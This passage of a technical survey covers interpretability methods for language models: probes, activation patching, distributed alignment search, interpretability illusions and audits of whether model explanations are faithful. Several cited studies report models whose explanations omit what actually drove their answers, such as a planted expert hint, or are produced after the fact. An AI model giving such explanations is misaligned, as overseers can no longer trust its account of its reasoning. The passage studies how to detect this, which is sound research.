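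Another option is to change the input. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* that experimenters who edit activations often cannot ensure that only the intended property changes. They instead edited Spanish sentences, for example changing "el programador talentoso" to "la programadora talentosa". Probes had predicted gender from whole-sentence activations with over 90 per cent accuracy, but this fell to about 60 per cent when the data included the edited sentences. Much of the original accuracy had therefore come from words that merely tend to accompany one gender. Experimenters can also use such pairs to swap a concept's value between inputs instead of deleting it.

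### The features behind a truth probe

Even when removing a probe's direction changes the output, the features that the probe weights most heavily may not have caused the change. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judged factual statements, having been instructed to answer incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, in this case 16,384. Each feature has a fixed direction and a strength that varies with the input.

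One ranking ordered the features by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and the other by how much a small change in each feature's strength would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one.

They then subtracted groups of features from the activations. Removing 16 features near the top of both lists flipped the answer for 13 per cent of statements, and removing 54 flipped it for 27 per cent. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading the most. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing the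 shared features flipped 12.2 per cent of answers and removing the probe-only ones flipped 8.5 per cent.

Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 per cent of the answers, so the direction did affect the output, although the study's title might suggest that the model ignored what the probe had found. Judging features by their alignment with the probe failed because it ignores how active they are. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by combining alignment with activity, removing them flipped 17.6 per cent of the answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction.

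It is less clear that the direction affected the answers by representing truth. In one test of the shared features, 86 of the 90 flips were from "True" to "False". Tiwari and colleagues see this as a sign that the features carry evidence for truth. But the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so there were far more of those answers to flip. About 12 per cent of the "True" answers flipped, compared with about 4 per cent of the "False" answers. Features that favoured the word "True" regardless of the statement could produce the same pattern.

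## Swapping a concept's value between two inputs

Removing a concept can make a network do worse, but so can many other kinds of damage. Swapping the concept's value for another allows a more exact prediction. If a network chooses verbs by the subject's number, then giving "the waitress" the number of "the waitresses" should change "is" to "are", and any other result counts against the explanation.

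### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers call this form of activation patching an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copies part of the source's activation into the run on the base. If that part is a single direction v, scaled to length 1, the patched activation is:

h′ = h_b + (v · h_s − v · h_b)v

Here h_b and h_s are the base and source activations. The component along v now has the source's value, and everything at right angles to v keeps the base's value.

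To predict the output after a swap, the experimenter writes down an algorithm that the network might be following. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a task with four objects, w, x, y and z. The answer is "true" if w = x and y = z, or if neither pair matches. One algorithm checks whether w = x, checks whether y = z, and compares the results.

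In the base input (A, A, B, B), both pairs match, and in the source input (A, B, C, D), neither does. The correct answer to each is "true". If the experimenter copies only the source's result for w = x into the base, the algorithm has one match and one mismatch, so it returns "false". A network that follows the algorithm should also switch to "false", even though it answers "true" to both original inputs.

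In the theory of causal abstraction, the algorithm is a correct simplified description of the network if every swap in the algorithm has the same effect as the corresponding swap in the network. Real networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (swaps after which network and algorithm agree) / (all swaps tested)

The experimenter also has to find the part of the activation that corresponds to each step of the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that returns "true" only if both its inputs are 1. It stores the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each entry of the activation mixes them. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), replacing the base's first input with the source's should produce "true", but copying over the first entry of the source's activation leaves the answer at "false". If the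 experimenter rotates the activations back by 20 degrees before the swap, each entry holds one input and the answer changes to "true".

Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the rotation. It rotates both activations, copies a chosen number of the rotated entries from the source to the base, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the rotation to bring the output closer to the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed.

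In a network trained on the four-object task, DAS reached 100 per cent accuracy in the first layer on its training examples. Swapping individual neurons reached 73 per cent at most. Geiger and colleagues also tried an algorithm that stores w and leaves all the comparisons to the final step. It solves the task equally well, but its predictions about swaps matched the network's output only about half the time, no better than guessing. The network's ordinary answers could not have distinguished between the two algorithms. A probe could have shown that the network encodes whether w = x, but not that it compares this result with whether y = z.

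Even a perfect score can leave it unclear what the swapped part represents. Geiger and colleagues studied a BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a part of the activation that perfectly matched a variable for whether one word implies the other. A second rotation split that part into representations of the two words, with 97 to 98 per cent accuracy. The researchers concluded that BERT had stored the words there rather than the relation between them.

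Researchers still rely on such scores to test detailed claims, such as the one in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) that the language model Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about concepts that repeat in a cycle. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes high accuracy to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis. But DAS selects a rotation for its effect on the output, so the rotation may produce the predicted answer in a way that the network never uses on its own.

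### How a swap can create an effect

This can happen in the small network that chooses between "is" and "are". Its output depends only on h1, the subject's number, and it ignores h2, the subject's gender. Take "the waitresses", (−1, −2), as the base and "the waiters", (−1, 2), as the source, and patch along v = (1, 1)/√2:

- The base's component along v is −3/√2 and the source's is 1/√2, a difference of 4/√2.
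- Multiplying this difference by v gives (2, 2), so the patched activation is (−1, −2) + (2, 2) = (1, 0).

Since h1 is now positive, the output changes from "are" to "is", even though both subjects are plural. Copying the source's whole activation gives (−1, 2), which leaves h1 at −1 and the verb as "are". Swapping along v adds the difference in gender to both entries, including the one for number.

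This direction can give a false algorithm perfect accuracy on swaps. Suppose an auditor proposes that the network chooses "is" for masculine subjects and "are" for feminine ones. The network's four subjects form eight ordered pairs of opposite gender, and in all eight, patching along v produces the verb that the false algorithm predicts. Here the auditor could reject the algorithm without any swaps, because the network ordinarily outputs "is" for "the waitress", where the algorithm predicts "are". This check would not work for a false algorithm that also predicts the network's ordinary outputs.

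*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a closely related effect, which it calls an interpretability illusion. The misleading direction combines a disconnected part, which differs between the inputs but cannot affect the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but has the same value for both inputs. Because the inputs differ in the disconnected part, patching along the combined direction also changes the dormant part. In the swap between "the waitresses" and "the waiters", gender is disconnected and number is dormant.

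Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. Its activation is (x, 0, x) and its output is 2h2 + h3, so x normally reaches the output through h3. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives the activation (3, 2, 1) and the output 5. The swap worked by activating h2, which is otherwise always zero, although it appears to have found where the network stores x.

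Makelov and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model predicts "Mary". Earlier research found that parts of layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name, here "John", came first or second, and that later layers use this to select the other name. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for this position in two places.

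One place was the output of layer 8. The other was inside that layer's MLP, a component that processes each token's vector separately and contributes little to this task. The MLP's internal vector has 3,072 entries, but the MLP outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the internal vector's dimensions cannot affect anything later. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed. A figure above 100 means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

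| Part copied from the source | Preference removed (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP vector | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole output of layer 8 | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned direction in the output of layer 8 | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

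Copying everything in the MLP made the model slightly more confident of the correct name, but copying one direction removed almost half of its preference for that name. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the layer's output kept most of its effect after the same removal, and further experiments supported the view that the model uses it.

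### Whether the effect is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activations naturally vary in ways that later steps ignore, so even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part, and finding one doesn't discredit the direction.

Wu and colleagues apply the test to h3 in the copying network, the route that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. Raising h3 by 2 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so h3 also has a disconnected part. Removing that part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along this vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8, not 5, which would make h3 an illusion too.

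That calculation uses the leftover vector at its reduced length. If the vector is scaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and h3 passes. But the supposedly illusory direction also passes, because only one direction in this network affects the output, and removing the disconnected part from either candidate leaves that direction. The test therefore can't distinguish the two candidates here. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this example, because rotating the activation can give the illusory direction the role of h3.

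The test is more informative in GPT-2, but Wu and colleagues regard a swap that flips 4.2 per cent of answers as a failure to find any relevant structure, given that the model solves the task about 92 per cent of the time. They add that a model's preference for the correct name can fall by half when that name's probability drops only from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one decision, so a component matters if swapping it halves the preference, even if swapping it alone rarely changes the answer.

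Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may just reproduce the source's answer. Because DAS learns its parameters, it needs many training examples and separate test examples.

For an audit, what the effect is called matters less than the claim it has to support. Wu and colleagues are right that a disconnected part is not enough to reject a direction, and a swap like the one in the MLP reveals a way to control the output. But an explanation that names a concept is a claim about what the network does when it runs without patching. The toy network does not use gender in that case, even though patching can make the verb depend on it.

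### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS limits the experimenter to rotations, but a network may encode a concept non-linearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the experimenter can transform the activations before the swap with any reversible function, called an alignment map.

With unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task can provably be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no two inputs produce the same activation in any layer, and that, for each output, every layer has an activation that produces it. The network must also have enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

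Roughly, the proof works because each activation identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated map can act like a lookup table. It looks up what the algorithm would have computed for the base and the source, then outputs an activation that makes the network produce the algorithm's answer. The experimenter then attributes to the network a computation that the map performed.

The experiments also included networks that couldn't do the task, which the theorem doesn't cover. Non-linear maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy with untrained networks on the four-object task, and nearly 100 per cent with untrained language models on a task like the one with Mary and John. An untrained network has learned no algorithm, so these scores must come largely from the map. Rotations can have this problem too. Geiger and colleagues had found that DAS could beat chance on an untrained network whose hidden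 layer was far larger than its input.

Testing on new examples gives some protection, but only if they differ from the training examples in the right way. The maps did well on held-out sentences that used the same names in new combinations, but the non-linear map failed when the training and test sentences had no names in common.

The dilemma resembles the dispute about how powerful a probe should be. A linear map may miss a concept that the network uses, but an unrestricted map can always find a match. Pimentel, who had argued for the strongest possible probes, co-authored the 2025 study, which offers no general rule for choosing between accuracy and simplicity. In one language model, linear maps became more accurate during training roughly as the model's own performance improved. The researchers found this intuitively reassuring but could not formally explain why it should count in favour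 of linear maps.

Philosophers of mind met the same problem when they asked what makes a physical system carry out a computation. If any mapping between physical and computational states is acceptable, almost any system carries out almost any computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) shows how a harmless-looking change of variables can alter the algorithm. For example, a circuit for the four-object task could compute whether w = x and, separately, compute the final answer from all four objects. No part of it would record whether y = z. But comparing the final answer with the result for w = x reveals whether y = z, so a reversible relabelling turns the circuit into one with a variable for each equality. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest judging such mappings partly by how well they generalise and predict.

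### Parasite features

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes spurious matches that link a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs by some property, to an unrelated steering direction, which changes the output. The alignment map uses the difference between inputs along the discriminative direction to push the activation along the steering direction.

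Their thought experiment starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with the subject's number. Someone adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, without changing the model's behavior. A map that combines this neuron with the direction for number can still make gender appear to control the verb. The swap along (1, 1)/√2 in the toy network has the same effect. Unlike Makelov and colleagues' dormant direction, the steering direction may be one the network always uses, as number is in the toy network.

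*Parasite Features* proves that a reversible linear map can produce such a match whenever the two directions exist and the groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. Linear maps can stretch as well as rotate, so they can enlarge the difference between groups until it crosses the boundary between outputs. A similar theorem holds for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

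In one experiment, researchers tried to make Pythia-1B, a small language model, use singular verbs after masculine subjects and plural verbs after feminine ones, a rule English doesn't have. They used a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the rotated coordinates. The swaps had a strong effect on held-out sentences, even though all the subjects were singular. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

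Nobody would propose that rule as an explanation, so Sutter, Yao and colleagues also tested a plausible one. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy, and researchers had proposed that it stores whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Rotations hadn't found this variable, but the slightly more flexible map did.

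To see what the map had found, the researchers moved activations around its two-dimensional space and recorded the outputs. Sums with and without a carry lay apart along one diagonal, but only movement along the other changed the answer. In a comparison case, genuine subject-verb number agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. Removing the two dimensions the map had found for addition lowered Llama's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent.

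The addition case is harder to judge than the gender case because carrying a one changes the tens digit. The small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that Llama doesn't use a carry, since other copies of the information may have survived the removal, but it suggests that Llama hardly needs the part the map found. The researchers could also use the distinction between carry and no carry to change answers by amounts other than 10, which suggests that the link to the output came from the map.

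### The whole activation as a reference

In both the toy network and GPT-2's MLP, copying part of the activation changes the output more than copying all of it, which is a warning sign. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains when this happens and proposes using a swap of the whole activation as a reference for every learned swap. The whole-activation swap requires no training and transfers everything the network computed for the source input at that layer and position.

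Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the difference between the two activations, and let w be the gradient of the output score, which shows how the score responds to small changes in the activation. To first order, meaning that the calculation treats this response as constant, patching along a direction d of length 1 changes the score by:

effect of d = (w · d)(d · Δ)

If d₁, d₂ and so on are directions at right angles that together span the whole space, their effects add up to the effect of the whole swap:

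Σᵢ (w · dᵢ)(dᵢ · Δ) = w · Δ

A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining directions push the output back. In the toy network, the score for "is" is h1, so w = (1, 0), and the difference between "the waiters" and "the waitresses" is Δ = (0, 4). The calculation is exact because the score is linear:

| Part copied | w · d | d · Δ | Change in the score for "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
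| (1, 1)/√2 | 1/√2 | 4/√2 | +2 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | 1/√2 | −4/√2 | −2 |
| Whole activation | – | – | 0 |

The largest effect that any single direction can have on this pair is ½(w · Δ + |w||Δ|), where |w| and |Δ| are the lengths of the vectors. For the toy pair this is ½(0 + 4) = 2, which the direction (1, 1)/√2 achieves. A training objective that rewards larger effects would therefore select this direction, even though the network never uses gender.

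DAS is usually trained with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the probability of the predicted answer rises. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the influence of this objective across 90 tasks and 14 language models. They began with the last activation before the output, where swapping the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. Swapping only the component along the direction learned with cross-entropy had a larger effect than this in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model.

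They then trained DAS from the same starting directions with an objective that penalised any departure from the total effect. The median difference from the total effect fell to 3.0 per cent. The network and the data had not changed, so most of the excess came from the objective.

Geometry predicts how large the excess can be. Suppose all the input pairs share one direction that affects the output, at an angle θ to the average change in the activation. Then:

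largest effect of one direction / effect of the whole swap = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, so most of the change in the activation was irrelevant to the answer. DAS could redirect this large irrelevant difference to affect the answer. At that angle, swapping along one direction could have about 3.3 times the effect of swapping the whole activation.

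In six smaller models, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. In one example, the prompt was "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". At the word "cherished" in layer 10, replacing the whole activation with the one from a negative review produced 9 per cent of the effect of switching the entire review. Swapping only the value along the learned direction produced 86 per cent. Much of this effect came through attention, the mechanism by which one token draws information from others. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held attention at its original values, the learned direction's effect fell to 9 per cent.

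At these inner positions, training the directions to match the input's total effect did not solve the problem, because a single word at one layer normally produces only part of that effect. The learned directions came close to the whole swap only when they were trained to match the whole swap's effect at the same place. Because that effect was the training target, matching it isn't independent evidence that a direction represents the right concept.

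The whole swap has limits as a reference too. It measures a net effect, so two influences within the same activation could cancel out, possibly because a second feature changes together with the concept. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on agreement tasks by changing only the subject's number and keeping the same noun, and the median excess was about as large as before. An excess also doesn't prove that a direction is false. In GPT-2, the direction in the output of layer 8 removed 140.7 per cent of the preference and the whole swap removed 123.6 per cent, although Makelov and colleagues had other evidence that the model uses that direction. The comparison can show that the excess is not evidence for the concept, but the direction needs separate tests.

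### What to report about a swap

A sound report starts with the experimenter's choices: the proposed algorithm, the layer and token position, the kind of alignment map, the number of dimensions swapped and the training objective. It gives the network's accuracy on the task without any swap, and the results for at least one rival algorithm that would give the same answers when nothing is swapped. It also describes how the test inputs differ from those used to train the map, for example by containing new names or nouns. The inputs in some test pairs should differ only in the concept. In other pairs, the concept should stay fixed while something else differs, to check that the output then stays the same.

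Along with accuracy, the report should give the size of the effect and compare it with the effect of a whole swap at the same place, with a margin of error for both. Accuracy alone can hide an excessively large effect, because it stops rising once every answer is correct. Tanyel and Ayvaz also recommend trying the whole swap with one other part of the sentence, in case the network needs both, and repeating the learned swap with attention held fixed. If the learned swap has an effect but the whole swap has no detectable one, they advise against treating the learned swap's effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

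The experimenter should also report what happened when they trained the same kind of map on an untrained network, and whether the swapped part could be split into simpler concepts, as in the BERT experiment.

For the toy network, such a report would show that patching along (1, 1)/√2 made the verb match the source's gender in all eight pairs of opposite gender, while copying the whole activation did so in only four. In the four pairs that differed only in gender, copying the whole activation never changed the verb. A reader could then see that the perfect score from patching did not support the claim that the network uses gender.

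## Matching the concepts in an explanation to activations

The interventions described so far test a concept that the experimenter has chosen. An explanation in ordinary sentences doesn't come with a list of concepts, so an auditor first has to work out which ones it names. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, automate the whole audit. They have a language model answer a question, ask it for "a simple explanation of your answer", and check the explanation in three steps:

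1. A second language model, the extractor, lists the concepts that the explanation gives as reasons.
2. An interpreter looks for each concept in a chosen set of activations that the first model computed before answering, and gives the concept a score I(c).
3. The faithfulness score F is the share of concepts that score above zero:

F = (named concepts with I(c) > 0) / (all named concepts)

F has two versions. In the probing-based version, I(c) is 1 if the interpreter finds the concept in at least one of the activations and 0 otherwise, so a 1 is evidence that the model had the information. In the importance-based version, I(c) measures how much the probability of the answer changes when the experimenter subtracts the concept from the activations, which is evidence that the model used the concept. Suppose the small network that chooses between "is" and "are" gave the subject's gender as the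 reason for its choice. The explanation would get a perfect probing-based score, because gender is decodable, but an importance-based score of zero if the experimenter subtracted the right direction for gender.

Neither version penalises an explanation for leaving something out. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8 per cent of the explanations gave the expert as the reason. An explanation that left out the expert and named only minor reasons the model had really used would still have an F of 100 per cent.

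### Two-hop questions

Bhan and colleagues used the probing-based score for questions that take two steps, or hops. To complete "The country of origin of the movie maker that directed the movie Persona is", a model can first recall that Ingmar Bergman directed *Persona* and then that Bergman came from Sweden. Bergman is the bridge between the two hops. If the explanation names him, the extractor returns his name and the interpreter checks the activations for it. The interpreter is Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into another prompt and has the model describe it in words. Since there is only one concept to find, each explanation scores 0 or 1.

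This is a sensible test case because the question doesn't include Bergman's name. If the name appears in the interpreter's output, it must come from knowledge stored in the model or the interpreter rather than from the prompt.

For each model, Bhan and colleagues sampled 1,500 questions that it had answered correctly and 1,500 that it had answered wrongly. The three columns about bridges give percentages for correct answers, then for wrong ones:

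| Model | Interpreter finds the named bridge (F) | Interpreter finds the right bridge | Explanation names the right bridge | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 48.4 / 57.6 | 48.3 / 47.4 | 58.0 / 56.0 | 7.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 60.8 / 55.0 | 58.5 / 44.3 | 74.0 / 55.4 | 16.6 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 68.8 / 60.2 | 64.9 / 46.9 | 77.8 / 55.6 | 22.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.1 / 32.6 | 52.9 / 29.6 | 70.2 / 37.9 | 21.2 |

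Among the Gemma models, the score for correct answers rises with model size. In every model except the smallest, correct answers score higher than wrong ones. Bhan and colleagues take this as evidence that correct reasoning tends to come with more faithful explanations. But Patchscopes has a model describe its own activations, so a larger model may also score higher because it is better at describing them.

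Failures to find the bridge are just as ambiguous. For 15 to 20 per cent of correct answers, the model named the right bridge in its explanation but the interpreter didn't find it. Bhan and colleagues call these cases "explainer parrot", meaning that the model gave the expected explanation without having reasoned that way, but the result would be the same if the interpreter had missed a bridge the model did use. On a harder set of questions called Socrates, Gemma-2 27B named the right bridge in 72.8 per cent of its explanations for correct answers, but the interpreter found the named bridge in only 27.3 per cent. The score can't show whether most of these explanations were made up afterwards or the method misses most of the bridges.

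### The parts nobody has verified

Each step of the audit can introduce errors. The extractor, Qwen3-32B, identified the bridge with 99.5 per cent accuracy when both hops were written out, but real explanations are less tidy. When Bhan and colleagues repeated the experiment with another extractor, Phi-4, the new scores correlated with the original ones at 0.87 to 0.91. The two extractors therefore mostly agree, although they could share mistakes.

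*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) found that models tend to work out the bridge in early layers, at the last token of the thing the question starts from, here "Persona". Bhan and colleagues therefore read seven layers at that token in the Gemma models. But the earlier study used Llama and Pythia models, and even in those the bridge was readable for only 46 to 75 per cent of correctly answered questions. It was also readable for 41 to 78 per cent of questions that the models got wrong despite knowing both facts separately, so finding the bridge doesn't show that the model went on to use it successfully.

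An example from Bhan and colleagues shows how the interpreter could mislead. A model correctly completed "The father of the spouse of Carol Chomsky is" with "William Chomsky", but its explanation named Carol's husband as Morris Halle. The interpreter's output was Noam Chomsky, so the explanation failed the check. Bhan and colleagues then shifted the model's activations in a direction associated with high faithfulness scores, and the new explanation named Noam Chomsky and passed. The first explanation was incorrect, but the interpreter was applied to the last token of "Carol Chomsky", and the surname alone might have produced the most famous person with that name, even if the model had not worked out whom Carol married.

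In the three Gemma models, the same push turned 9 to 11 per cent of failed explanations into passes. NeuroFaith was also the test for the new explanations, so any mistake of this kind would count as an improvement.

### One match among many readings

The last unverified part is the threshold for saying that a concept is present. In the two-hop experiment, one match anywhere is enough. Suppose the interpreter wrongly finds an absent concept in a share q of its readings, and these errors are independent. With m readings, the probability of at least one false match is:

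P = 1 − (1 − q)^m

If q is 2 per cent, a single reading is quite reliable, but the errors add up:

| Readings | Probability of finding an absent concept (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 13 |
| 14 | 25 |
| 50 | 64 |

With 50 activations, a model that named only absent concepts would still score about 64 per cent. NeuroFaith makes 14 readings of each Gemma model by inserting each of the seven activations at two layers. Biran and colleagues used a much looser criterion. They inserted every layer's activation into every layer and generated three texts each time, or about 3,000 texts per question for a 32-layer model. They counted the bridge as found if any of these texts named it.

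Real errors aren't independent, since neighbouring layers contain much of the same information. If all the readings had the same errors, extra readings would add no false matches and P would stay at q. Bhan and colleagues found only a 10 per cent gap between scores based on one activation and scores based on all seven, which suggests that the table overstates the problem for their method. But the small gap doesn't show that the matches are correct, because if the surname "Chomsky" causes a false match in one layer, it will probably cause one in the next.

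Nobody has measured q for this experiment, but Bhan and colleagues' breakdown of the results gives some indication of it. When a model answered correctly but its explanation named a bridge other than the right one, the interpreter still found the named bridge in 17 to 29 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Some of these matches may reflect real alternative routes to the answer, and others may be false. An auditor could separate the two better by also searching each question's activations for plausible names taken from other questions. The share of these names that the interpreter reported finding would estimate the false-positive rate of the whole search, including the effect of any dependence between layers.

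*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares such errors to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights. Some components of its activations correlated with whether film reviews were positive, at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

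For the search with 50 readings, a standard correction would lower the allowed error rate of each reading to 0.1 per cent, which keeps the chance of any false match below 5 per cent. Another option is to require at least four matches, which an absent concept would produce only about 1.8 per cent of the time if errors are independent and each reading has a 2 per cent error rate. Either rule would miss more of the concepts that are present, especially those that appear in only one or two layers, and neither would help if the interpreter makes the same mistake everywhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network as well, since a result can be well above chance and still be no better than what random weights produce.

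### Subtracting the concepts an explanation names

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends a stronger test. If a model's explanation attributes its output to a feature, removing that feature should make the output less likely. NeuroFaith's importance-based score follows this idea. Bhan and colleagues used the score for two classification tasks, sorting news articles into four subjects (AGNews) and contract clauses into four types (Ledgar).

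They started with a fixed list of concepts, such as "financial markets" and "athletic competitions", and texts labelled for each. As a concept's direction in each layer, they used the difference of averages, one of the ways of fitting a CAV. They subtracted this direction from the activation at the final token, increasing the amount from zero to the full length in steps of a tenth, and fitted a straight line to the probability of the model's answer:

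probability of the answer = β₀ + β₁λ

Here λ is the amount subtracted and the slope β₁ is the concept's importance. They set it to zero if a t-test gave a p-value above 0.01. The table shows average faithfulness scores, in per cent, for correct answers and then for wrong ones:

| Model | News articles | Contract clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 54.6 / 65.1 | 58.9 / 40.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 96.0 / 92.3 | 56.0 / 58.3 |
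| Gemma-2 27B | 74.0 / 72.4 | 53.0 / 31.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.6 / 84.1 | 94.8 / 84.4 |

Correct answers had higher scores in six of the eight comparisons, but larger models did not consistently do better.

These scores are hard to interpret. As written, the formulas count only concepts with a positive slope towards F. A concept would therefore count if removing it made the answer more likely, which is the opposite of what the explanation implies. The mistake may be only in the notation, but we can't tell from the formulas which concepts contributed to the scores.

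The significance test is also less strict than it looks. The network gives essentially the same output for the same input and subtraction, so the eleven points contain almost no random noise. The test therefore mainly measures how straight the line is, so it would detect a tiny but steady effect and could miss a large one that rose and then fell.

Bhan and colleagues used only layers where a probe for the concept had an F1 score above 60 per cent. F1 combines the share of the probe's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. But under the usual definition of F1, a probe that marked every text as containing the concept would pass this threshold if more than 43 per cent of the texts contained it.

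The directions may also capture related concepts. Articles that mention athletic competitions are nearly all about sport, so subtracting the "athletic competitions" direction probably removes much of "sport" too. The probability of the answer "sport" would then fall even if the model had never used the narrower concept. The extractor adds another bias, because Bhan and colleagues asked it only about concepts labeled as present in the article. If an explanation cited something that wasn't in the article, it would not affect the score.

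Eftekharizadeh's experiments show how much a better control can matter. In the model with the largest effect, changing activations along a direction for the expert's suggestion affected the explanation more in all three runs than changing them along a comparable random direction. But a direction fitted in the same way to shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. A similar control for NeuroFaith would fit each concept's direction to shuffled labels, ideally shuffled only among texts of the same class, and report how often those directions count as important.

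Bhan and colleagues tested their two-hop verdicts against the models' behaviour. If an explanation is faithful and names the wrong bridge, telling the model the right one should help it answer. They combined this test with two similar ones and compared NeuroFaith with two existing measures of faithfulness. NeuroFaith did best in six of nine comparisons on 352 questions. On the full dataset, eight of its nine scores were in the expected direction. So the verdicts seem to carry some information about how the models reason, but these tests don't show how many individual verdicts are wrong, and they don't cover the classification scores.

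### Features shared by two routes to an answer

Other methods compare what happens inside the model on two occasions, without using an extractor. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to choose products for fictional characters with known preferences. They then measured which parts of the trained weights mattered for making the choices and which mattered for describing the preferences. The similarity between the two averaged 0.34 in models that described the preferences accurately and 0.08 in models that didn't. An advantage of this test is that the correct answers are known. But all the accurate models were built on a later stage of training than the inaccurate ones, so something else about that stage might explain the difference.

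In September 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues applied a similar idea to chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They compared a direct pass, in which the model answers immediately, with a pass in which the same model first writes out its reasoning, then processes the question and the reasoning together. In each pass, they took the activation at the position where the model is about to answer and split it into features with the same sparse autoencoder (SAE).

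Let a be the strengths of the features in the direct pass and b their strengths after the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues measure overlap in three ways:

- **CC-SAE** is the cosine similarity of a and b, which takes the strengths of the features into account.
- **Jaccard similarity** is the number of features active in both passes divided by the number active in either.
- **Recall** adds up the strengths in b of all features active in the direct pass and divides by the total strength in a.

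For example, if a = (3, 4, 0) and b = (3, 0, 4), they share only the first feature. CC-SAE is 9/25 (0.36), Jaccard similarity is 1/3, and recall is 3/7 (about 0.43). Unlike ordinary recall, this measure can exceed 1 if the shared features are stronger after the reasoning.

To test whether the shared features matter, Wang and colleagues subtract them from the activation r in the direct pass and measure the drop in the probability of the answer y:

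Δp = P(y | r) − P(y | r without the shared features)

They tested five models on four sets of questions, using only cases in which both passes gave the same answer. Overlap was generally high, but it was only weakly related to Δp. When they split the cases at the median of each measure, 54 per cent of those with high CC-SAE also had high Δp, compared with about 50 per cent expected if the two were unrelated. The ratio of these percentages, called the lift, averaged 1.08 and was below 1 in one of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Measuring only overlap would therefore tell a researcher almost nothing about whether the shared features affect the answer.

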